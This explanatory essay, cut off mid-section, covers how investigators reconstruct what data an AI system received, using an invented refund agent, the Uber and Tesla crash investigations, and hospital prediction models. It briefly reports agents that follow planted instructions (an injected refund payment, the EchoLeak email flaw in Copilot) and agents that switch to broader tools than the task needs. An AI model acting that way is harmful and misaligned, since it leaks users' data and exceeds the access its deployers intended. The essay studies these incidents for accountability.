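# What an AI system could see when it acted, and what it was designed to see

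## Intended, reachable, delivered and recorded data

An AI system acts on the data that reaches it at that moment. A car's driving software acts on camera and radar readings, a hospital's prediction model on entries in a patient's file, and an office assistant on emails and documents. The system's designers and the organisation that deploys it intend it to use certain data for each task. It may receive more or less than they intended, or an out-of-date version, and sometimes an outsider has planted part of the data. When the system then does harm, investigators have to reconstruct what data it had, often from little more than a log.

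"The system's data" can mean four things: the data its designers meant it to use, the data it was able to read, the data it received, and the data someone kept a record of. An investigator who confuses them may blame the wrong component or the wrong people.

### How data reaches an agent

The distinctions are easiest to miss with agents, which are built on large language models. A large language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only what is in its context window, the limited input it can process in one call. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for software developers, uses "context" for everything that goes into such a call.

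Engineers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a database search, a browser or a command that issues a payment, and running it repeatedly. The model receives its instructions and the task, then produces a request to use a tool. Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model runs again on the longer input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how scaffolding may combine the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and whatever the tools have returned into this input.

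A company's files will not fit into a context window, so a retrieval step selects what to load. In one common arrangement, software searches an index of the documents before the model runs and inserts the best matches. In another, the agent starts with pointers such as file names and web links and loads the contents as it goes. According to Anthropic's guide, the second arrangement is slower but avoids relying on an out-of-date index. Long tasks add a further step called compaction, in which the model summarises its history and the scaffolding starts a fresh context window from the summary. A careless summary can omit a detail that only later proves important. A document that was in the input early in a task may be gone by the time the agent acts.

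### The four sets and the gaps between them

*Intended data* is the data that the designers or the deploying organisation meant the system to use for a task. Specifications, contracts and manuals describe part of it, and only the people who wrote them know the rest.

*Reachable data* is everything that the system's permissions, connections and tools allowed it to read at the time, which can be far more than the intended data. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. A classic GitHub access token with repository scope gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can open. A narrower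 token would suit this task but block the next one, repairing a failed build, because that involves writing code. Asking the user to approve each extension of access may be a weak check, since the paper cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

An agent's reach also changes during a task, and what it has already read stays in the context window after a permission is withdrawn. The permissions in force when a payment went out can therefore be narrower than those the agent had when it gathered its material.

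*Delivered data* is what entered the system as input before it acted, including instructions and statements about the system's surroundings. Such statements count because they can change what the system does, even though people wouldn't normally call them data. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 43 tasks each and made one decisive record unavailable. The agents still took the action in 23, 20 and 23 of the 43 cases. The researchers then had the requester add that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Oddly, this reassurance made the agents hold back, and the counts fell to 6, 10 and 6.

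The EU's AI Act has a similar term, "input data", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as data provided to or directly acquired by a system "on the basis of which the system produces an output". The last clause seems to presuppose that the data influenced the output, which is often the point in dispute. The term "delivered data" applies whether or not the data had any influence.

*Recorded data*, or simply the record, is whatever somebody stored about all this and can examine afterwards. It can be incomplete even when logging is switched on. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) studied agents with a memory of earlier tasks. The scaffolding might insert remembered text into the request to the model without saving it in its own history, so they recorded each request as it left for the model. They also had to distinguish entries that arrived whole from those cut short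 by a length limit, because a log containing only a document's title would not show the difference.

Four gaps follow from these definitions.

The widest gap is usually between the data a system was intended to see and the data it could reach. Being able to reach extra data doesn't mean the system read it, and the gap would matter less if agents kept to the narrowest tool that does the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most used more powerful tools than they needed at a noticeable rate. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10% of cases. Many agents switched to broader tools after a few failures with the narrow ones.

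Intended data may also fail to arrive. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that looks up each user's order history. When the database limits the number of requests, the lookup fails and the agent offers generic advice, so the user still sees an answer. This is worrying because, in an experiment by Lin and colleagues, agents missing the decisive record went ahead in roughly half the cases.

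Stale or false data reached the system from the right source but did not match the world. Stale data had once been correct, while false data was wrong from the start, whether because a clerk made a mistake or because an attacker falsified it.

Finally, some delivered data may not have been recorded. This limits what anyone can find out later but doesn't affect what the system does.

English administrative law has long required public officials to consider all the relevant information, leave out the irrelevant, and not rely on relevant information that is factually wrong, as Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. These duties match the ways delivered data can differ from intended data: something is missing, something extra is included, or something is incorrect. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the law's method of reviewing how a decision came about without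 having to explain the inner workings of the person or system that made it, but they do not propose imposing the public-sector standard on private companies.

### An invented example: the refund agent

The following example and its numbers are invented. A retailer runs an agent that handles refund requests. For each request, the designers meant the agent to use 200 policy documents and the requesting customer's order record, 201 items in total. The agent's account gives it access to the whole customer-service store, which holds 5,201 items, including those 201.

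A customer asks for her money back on a kettle. Eight items from the store enter the model's input. Six belong to the intended set: her order record and five policy documents. The other two are another customer's order and an old internal email in which a manager waived the 30-day limit as a favour. The agent pays a refund that the policy forbids. Its log lists five items: her order record, three of the policy documents and the other customer's order. The email is not on the list. (The customer's message and the system prompt also entered the input. A full account would include them; the count here covers only items from the store.)

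| Gap | Calculation | Actual size | What the log alone suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable but not intended | 5,201 − 201 | 5,000 | Nothing |
| Intended but never delivered | 201 − 6 | 195 | 197 |
| Delivered but not intended | 8 − 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Delivered but not recorded | 8 − 5 | 3 | Nothing |

The size of each group is a poor guide to its importance. Nearly all of the 195 intended items that never arrived were unnecessary, because a refund on a kettle does not depend on the policy for gift cards. The omissions matter if the page that sets the 30-day limit is among the 195. The 5,000 surplus items are a measure of what could have gone wrong, and in this case the trouble may have come through one of them.

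If the investigator has the design documents, the permission settings and a log whose entries are genuine, she can conclude that at least five items entered the input and that at least one of them was not intended to be there. She can establish from the settings that 5,000 items were reachable. She can also conclude that at most 197 intended items were not delivered.

She cannot conclude that all 197 failed to arrive, because two of them were in the input and missing only from the log. If one of those two is the page with the 30-day limit, she will blame the retrieval software for a logging fault. She also cannot rule out the email, because an incomplete log may have left it out. The other customer's order is the only odd thing she can see, so she will suspect it. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an incomplete record can show that there is a problem but suggest that it lies in the wrong place.

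If the store keeps its own access log and that log shows eight reads, she knows that three items are missing from the agent's log, and she may be able to name them. But a read from the store doesn't prove delivery, because the scaffolding may have cut the text before passing it on.

The numbers in the table would be the same if the order record were out of date. For example, the record might have come from a copy made overnight, while the live database shows that the company had already refunded the order at nine in the morning. The record would still count as intended, reachable, delivered and recorded, even though it was wrong. Counting items by name cannot detect this error, which can be found only by comparing a version number or time stamp with the history of the database.

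### Delivered data need not have influenced the action

Even with a perfect log containing all eight items, the investigator would not know whether the email led to the refund. The email was in the agent's input and the refund is consistent with it, but the agent might have issued the refund anyway.

Agents leave much of what they receive unused. Xu and colleagues examined 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent with three memory systems, using another AI model as judge. Of the delivered entries that were relevant to the task, between 51.3% and 79.7% went unused, depending on the memory system, meaning the agent did not act on them, open a fuller version or mention them. Redundancy explains only part of this, since many of the unused entries contained something new. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports a similar pattern in scientific diagnosis, where agents usually came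 across the key evidence but often failed to act on it. These are laboratory tasks, and an AI judge makes mistakes, so the percentages should not be applied to refunds. They are still high enough that no one should presume an agent used the data it received.

A match between data and action is also weak evidence that the data influenced the action. The agent may have had the same information from another source, or may already have been heading that way. Xu and colleagues therefore had their judge compare each entry with everything else in the input and with the agent's earlier steps before crediting it with an action. Of the 714 entries that the agent acted on, the judge could not determine whether 213 had helped or harmed. Delays also complicate the matching, since in about half of the 714 cases the first action credited to an entry came at a later step than the one at which the entry arrived.

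The opposite error is to dismiss an item because it looks irrelevant. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) placed a passage directly before a fixed task and found that mere exposure could shift the model's decision. The model sometimes cited the passage as a reason even when it acknowledged that the passage proved little, but its stated reasons do not establish the cause either. The other customer's order has nothing to do with the kettle, but it cannot be ruled out as a cause just because a sensible clerk would have ignored it.

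Software can help with some of the tracing. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) built a test that gives a system an agent's history and a question about one action, such as which policy it rested on. For example, an agent may cancel a flight because of a rule about passenger numbers, not because of a baggage rule in the same history. Liu and colleagues' best system named the right source for 64.5% of the questions. They add that even a correct answer traces only the visible history and does not show what happened inside the model. Lin and colleagues likewise say that a trace shows what was available and what the agent did, but does not establish what the model relied on.

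Finding the cause of a bad outcome requires changing the input and checking whether the outcome changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that restores the exact state of the run at a chosen step, alters or redraws that step, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input, and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. In Shah's example, a refund agent reads a planted instruction and later issues a payment. The payment step is usually the wrong one to blame, because the agent had already committed to paying at an earlier step. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers, and hosted models do not reproduce their past behaviour exactly.

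In the kettle case, an investigator would test the email's effect by running the agent repeatedly with and without it. If refunds become much rarer without the email, it mattered. But investigators can't remove an item if they don't know it was in the input. Working from the actual log of five items, the investigator would remove the other customer's order, see little change, and perhaps conclude that the surplus data had nothing to do with the refund.

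### Which party each gap points to

The gaps matter for accountability because different people can close them. If an agent could reach far more than its task required, investigators would first question the deployer, the organisation that runs the system and granted the permissions. If the product came only with broad permissions, they would question the designer instead. If intended data never arrived, they would look to whoever built the retrieval or operates the connections, and if data was stale, to the supplier or keeper of the database. For planted data, they would look to the attacker, and then to whoever failed to block the attack. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to the company, in which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private information. They observe that in such a case the designer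 can filter inputs better while somebody else blocks the hostile source, so one incident may leave two parties with something to fix. If data went unrecorded, investigators would question the operator who configured the logging or the vendor whose software skipped the entry. If the right data arrived, current and complete, and the agent still acted wrongly, they would examine the model and question its developer.

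These are starting points for an inquiry and don't establish who was at fault. In the refund case, an inquiry would look at the retailer's permission settings to explain the email and at its database team to explain the overnight copy, while the software vendor may be responsible for the missing log entry. All three may have contributed, and each party has a reason to favor an explanation in which another's gap was the deciding factor.

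Design documents can't show what a system could see when it acted, because they describe only the data it was intended to see. A specification that lists 200 policies and one order record is accurate about the kettle but doesn't mention the email. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording "what actually occurs" because specifications and official workflows tend to differ from daily practice. There are several competing views of what such a record should contain, but it has to come from the run itself.

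The intended set can also be uncertain, since often no one has written it down item by item. Users' requests are vague, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that when permissions are derived from the wording of a task, the task's boundaries can be ambiguous and a manipulated request may ask for more than anyone intended. Intent covers what a system may do with data as well as what it may read. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that operate a user's applications and write messages on the user's behalf. These agents see both items that belong in the message and items that must stay out of it, and a list of permitted files would not separate the two.

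The retailer may say that "policy documents" obviously meant the 200 published ones. The vendor may reply that the retailer asked for an agent that follows company practice, and that a manager's email is evidence of that practice. If nobody defined the term beforehand, whether the agent received one unintended item or two depends on whose reading is accepted, and nobody can settle that from a log.

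## Two car crashes and the records of what the cars perceived

A car with automated driving software keeps a much fuller record than the refund agent's five-item log. Its computers can store what the sensors detected, how the software classified each object, and where it predicted the object would go. Most of what outsiders know about the last seconds before two fatal crashes comes from such records. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and Uber gave the car's data to federal investigators. A Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. Tesla told her family's lawyers that it did not have the data they wanted, although a copy was on its servers.

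### Tempe: the last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 45 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an experimental system that did all the driving on routes the company had mapped. An Uber employee, the "vehicle operator", sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Neither she nor the system braked for Herzberg, who died at the scene.

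The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, learned of the crash the next day and sent a team. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline that investigators built from the car's data. The car perceived its surroundings mainly through cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

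| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No prediction | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (lidar) | Nowhere | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns | None |
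| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alert sounds, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car was about 350 feet away when its radar first detected her, and the system reported no sensor faults during the trip. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

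The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan that the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone who read only the speed column might think that the car was reacting to Herzberg. The investigators could tell why it slowed because Uber's system had stored its plans as well as its movements. Because of a slight communication delay in the system, they could not tell whether the final, emergency slowdown began before the operator grabbed the wheel.

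### Why detection did not lead to a prediction

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, the series of positions at which the sensors had already detected it, and from a "goal" that depended on the kind of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane.

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's tracking history, so each time Herzberg's label changed, it had to predict her path again from only her latest position. If the new label was "unknown object", the software assigned her no goal, so it treated her as stationary and ignored her unless she was directly in the car's way. If the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle" and lasted for more than one reading, the software predicted that she would move along the lane she was in, parallel to the car. Both predictions were wrong,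 and until 1.5 seconds before impact both implied that there was nothing to avoid.

By design, the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians who crossed a road away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from a person's speed and direction if it had recognised them as a pedestrian and kept that label, but it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. To predict that she would cross, it needed a correct label that lasted, a record of her movement that survived a change of label, or a default assumption that a person in the road might be crossing it.

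Uber's staff knew that people jaywalked, but they never built that expectation into the software. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times.

In the terms used for the refund agent, the delivered data was good, because the sensors supplied Herzberg's position over more than five seconds. But not every part of the system had all of that data. After each change of label, the part that predicted her path had only a single position to work from, because another part of the design excluded the earlier ones. A list of everything that entered the car's computer would not have revealed this. The investigators also needed the intermediate results, meaning the labels and predictions at each moment, and Uber's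 explanation of the rules that connected them.

### The second in which the car did not brake

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or to increase its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held back its braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had introduced it because experimental software raises false alarms, and braking violently for no reason is also dangerous. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. However, the system did not alert her when the delay began.

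When it ended, the car would brake if braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. In this crash, the alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late for any human driver to use it.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the earlier failure contributed more to the death than this lost second did. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when suppression began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that instant would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 18 mph, which is far more survivable. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than it had, and it would still have struck her at about 35 mph. (The calculation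 ignores the mild braking for the turn.) Uber later removed the suppression, allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Both companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. The Volvo system was off, so it recorded nothing about how it would have responded.

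Volvo tried to fill that gap by simulating 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its own braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, provided some independent support when it drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

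Uber also ran its September 2018 software through a simulation of the crash. The newer version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This was a kind of replay, but Uber had changed several things at once. The software now kept an object's history, allowed for jaywalking and handled emergencies differently, and it also labelled Herzberg correctly. The result is evidence that the newer version would have saved her, but it doesn't show which of the changes would have been enough, and it came from the company whose software was in question.

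### What the record established about Uber and its operator

The log showed that the sensors had detected Herzberg. It suggested that the failure came from particular design rules, which Uber had chosen. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it should have expected. It also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's automatic braking without matching its capabilities, and for moving from two operators per car to one in the autumn of 2017.

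The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Video from an inward-facing camera showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The phone was out of the camera's view, but it was probably playing a television show, which the streaming company's records showed was playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

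Uber already had videos of its operators but seldom looked at them. It caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

The videos from the forward-facing cameras could have misled people in the operator's favour, because a recording shows what the camera picked up and is poor evidence of what a person in the driver's seat could see. In the videos, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, as if she had stepped out of the dark. But investigators who went to the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video suggested. A police officer driving the same Volvo at 5 mph spotted a stand-in pedestrian when the car was 637 feet from the impact site. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two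 to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails, as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing where she did, with methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's inadequate supervision of testing.

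That ranking is open to argument. The log establishes the order and timing of events, which fit either ranking. The NTSB itself wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If so, a design that depends on one bored person to notice a rare failure is a strong candidate to rank first. The agency does not assign legal fault, and federal law forbids using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

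The courts did not decide whether the software rules were defective either. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against the company. They did charge the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

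### Key Largo: a snapshot that Tesla could not find

A jury did have to decide such a question about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that can control a car's speed and steering while the driver remains responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the shoulder. Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured. Her family sued Tesla in 2021, Angulo sued in 2022, and the court combined the cases.

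The dispute over evidence concerned what Tesla calls a "snapshot". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how it works. After a crash, the car's computer gathers the relevant data into one package, compresses it and sends it to Tesla, whose software unpacks it and distributes the files across its servers. Tesla can use these files to make an "augmented video" designed to show what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding. Tesla's staff can find a particular car's files by searching an index for the identification number of the Autopilot computer or of the trip.

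*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, reported from court documents that Tesla's servers received the snapshot on the night of the crash and sent the car an automatic confirmation. Moments later the car "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion, which was standard practice. Unlinking generally removes a file from the directory but leaves its contents in storage until other data overwrites them.

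From then on nobody outside Tesla could easily get at the data. The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers but could not read them. About two months after the crash, its lead investigator, Corporal David Riso, took two of them to a Tesla service centre. They were the media unit behind the central screen and the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. A technician gave Riso a thumb drive and told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

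The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla produced footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It said it had searched its servers under both identification numbers, found no entry, and concluded that the car had never sent the package. At a hearing in May 2024, it told the court it had no log data beyond what it had handed over.

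As with the refund agent's log, a missing entry did not prove that the data had never arrived. Tesla had established only that a search of its index turned up no entry, but it told the other side, in effect, that the data did not exist.

### How the plaintiffs recovered the data

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. They consulted a hacker known as "greentheonly", who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected strongly, because starting such a computer can trigger software updates that could overwrite files already marked for deletion. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, made a similar point about the 2019 visit to the service centre.

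The two sides agreed on terms and inspected the units together on 30 October 2024. Tesla extracted more log data from the media unit but still produced no snapshot. The hacker worked from a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's storage, so nothing he did could alter the original. Within minutes he found the files marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot just after the crash. The plaintiffs now had their data, five and a half years after the crash, and over the next few days the hacker used it to make an augmented video.

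Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. The company called its failure to produce the snapshot a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Post that Tesla had been "clumsy" and described a "perfect storm".

The plaintiffs disputed this. They alleged that Tesla had indexed the snapshot properly and that somebody had later tried to delete it on purpose. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team gave them some support, testifying that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database.

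In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom rejected the accusation of bad faith. She found too little evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it, but described a "negligent failure" to find and produce data it had from the beginning. The plaintiffs had asked her to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or, failing that, to treat it as proven that Autopilot was defective. She refused both requests, partly because the plaintiffs now had the data and the trial was still three months away. Instead, she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' recovery and testing costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

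In her order, she was deciding whether the plaintiffs had met a very high standard of proof for an extreme penalty. She made no finding on how the index entries had come to be missing, so her ruling doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the files. But it would also be wrong to repeat the allegation of tampering without saying that she did not accept it.

### What the recovered data showed

In the video the jury watched, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which is about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds of travel at a steady 62 mph. It also plans a path straight through the parked vehicle. The plaintiffs had earlier claimed that the log data would prove the car's radar had picked up the SUV from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds. The judge recorded this as their argument and made no finding on it.

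Both sides said the video helped them. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Smith told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" such data, because it showed that McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road.

Smith's argument depends on when a driver could have seen the SUV, which the video does not measure. Tesla's software detected the SUV at 170 feet, but a driver might have been able to see it much sooner. In Tempe, investigators returned to the road at night and tested separately what a driver could see. But detection alone does not prove a defect either. The plaintiffs also had to persuade the jury that the car should have responded to what it detected, or that Autopilot should not have been running there.

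The second of these ideas was central to the case. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court held before the trial that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could switch it on where it was not designed to work. Uber's software, by contrast, would not start outside a mapped route. The Key Largo case was therefore partly about intended use. The plaintiffs were asking why Tesla had let the system run on that road, and the snapshot was of little help with that question because it recorded what the car perceived there.

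### The verdict and the rulings after it

Before the case reached the jury, Judge Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant (Fortune, 2025). The claims of defective design and failure to warn remained.

The trial lasted three weeks. In August 2025, after deliberating for less than a day, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks the award against Tesla into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages divided between them. The total, $242.6 million, is usually rounded to $243 million. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement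 offer before the trial.

The missing snapshot's contribution to this result is hard to judge. Thadani and Siddiqui quote an unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking who believed the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla devoted much of its post-trial motion to the subject, which it called irrelevant. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can separate their view of Autopilot from their view of how Tesla handled the evidence. The sum they awarded is therefore not a reliable measure of what the snapshot revealed.

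In August 2025, Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also argued that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Judge Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla had indicated that it would appeal, so a higher court could still change the outcome.

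### When the party under investigation holds the record

The two cases do differ, but in Tempe too the record came from the company under investigation. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber supplied a summary of the relevant data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Uber's chief of staff and a Volvo adviser were two of the three members of the group responsible for this part of the inquiry.

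The investigators could check some of Uber's data against Volvo's recording modules, which had stored between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact and agreed with Uber's data on the vehicle's movements. But the modules did not record how Uber's software had labelled Herzberg, so the NTSB depended on Uber for the most important column of the timeline. Uber seems very unlikely to have invented the sequence of labels, because it reflects so badly on the company's software. If the labels had favoured Uber, the investigators would have had less reason to trust them and little to check them against.

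Uber may also have risked less by cooperating. NTSB investigations have no opposing parties, and nobody can use the agency's reports against a company in a suit for damages. Tesla faced such a suit, and the plaintiffs meant to use whatever it handed over. These circumstances may explain the companies' different conduct as much as their characters do.

Some evidence suggests that Key Largo was not an isolated lapse. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that in October 2025 the judge in a different Florida lawsuit over a death found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" towards orders to hand over documents. The orders covered company documents rather than data from a crashed car, and a different judge made the finding on different facts, so it doesn't prove bad faith in the Benavides case. But the finding makes it harder to assume that a court order is enough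 to obtain such records.

A manufacturer can control the record even without refusing to produce it, because it decides what the car stores, in what format, and for how long, except where legal rules on vehicle data recorders apply. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla kept crash data in a proprietary format that investigators could not read without the company's help, whereas data from aircraft recorders is easy to access. This is why Riso, who lawfully possessed the computers, had to take them to a Tesla service centre and rely on the company's technician to read them and tell him whether the contents were usable.

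Outsiders learned the truth in Key Largo because there was a second copy of the data beyond Tesla's control. It was largely luck that the Highway Patrol had kept the Autopilot computer for more than five years and that nothing had overwritten the snapshot in that time. The copy also contained the confirmation of receipt, which disproved Tesla's claim that the car had never sent the data. Another search of Tesla's servers would not have provided that evidence. In Tempe, the streaming company's records similarly contradicted the operator's account of her phone use.

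The hacker doubts that anyone could repeat the recovery. He told the Post that Tesla has been tightening access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today. If he is right, a family in the same position could rely only on Tesla's own search.

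## Hospital prediction models: research data and live data

A hospital patient's file keeps changing, unlike the data that investigators wanted from the two cars, which covered a few seconds and stayed the same afterwards. Laboratories add results, nurses enter readings at the end of a shift, doctors cancel orders, and billing staff add diagnosis codes after the patient has gone home. A year later, the file gives a fuller and more accurate account of a given morning than anyone had at the time.

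Hospitals use these files to run prediction models, which estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to develop an infection. Developers usually build and test such a model on a research database, a copy of many patients' files made after the events they record. The hospital then runs the model on live files, which contain only what has arrived so far. Because a research database can include data from after the moment of prediction, a model may look accurate in development by using information it will never have in time.

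### A blood result that arrives too late

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 10:00. A nurse took a blood sample at 08:00, but the laboratory will not report the result until 14:00. On the ward, the model has to make its estimate without that result.

A year later, a developer reconstructs that morning from the research database to train a new model. The database lists each result under the time the sample was taken, so a query for everything up to 10:00 returns the blood result. The query has to filter by the time each result became available instead.

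| Condition in the query | Time tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sample taken by 10:00 | 08:00 | Wrongly includes the result |
| Result available by 10:00 | 14:00 | Correctly leaves it out |

The second query needs a database that stores both times. MIMIC, a widely used public collection of hospital records, has both for laboratory results. Its "charttime" is usually when staff took the specimen, and its "storetime" is when the result became available to the people treating the patient. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, a 2026 audit of a test for forecasting models, gives the general rule that a model may receive only items that were available by the time of the prediction, and calls a test that obeys this rule "point-in-time correct".

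Corrections are harder to handle. Suppose the laboratory reports a potassium level at 09:00 and corrects it at 11:00, and the database overwrites the old value. If the entry keeps its 09:00 time stamp, a query for the data available at 10:00 returns the corrected value, which nobody had yet. If the entry takes the 11:00 time stamp, the query returns no potassium level, although the live model received the original, incorrect one. Only a database that keeps every version can return what was there at 10:00. A single entry can also combine information recorded at different times. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), a system that searches hospital records for evidence, withholds the duration and amount of a treatment until the treatment is complete, because the database stores them in the same row as its start.

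Even the correct query returns only the data that was reachable at 10:00. The model may have received less, because the software that carries data from the laboratory to the model may run hours behind. The hospital has to save the input when the model runs to know what the model received.

### How common the error is, and how much it matters

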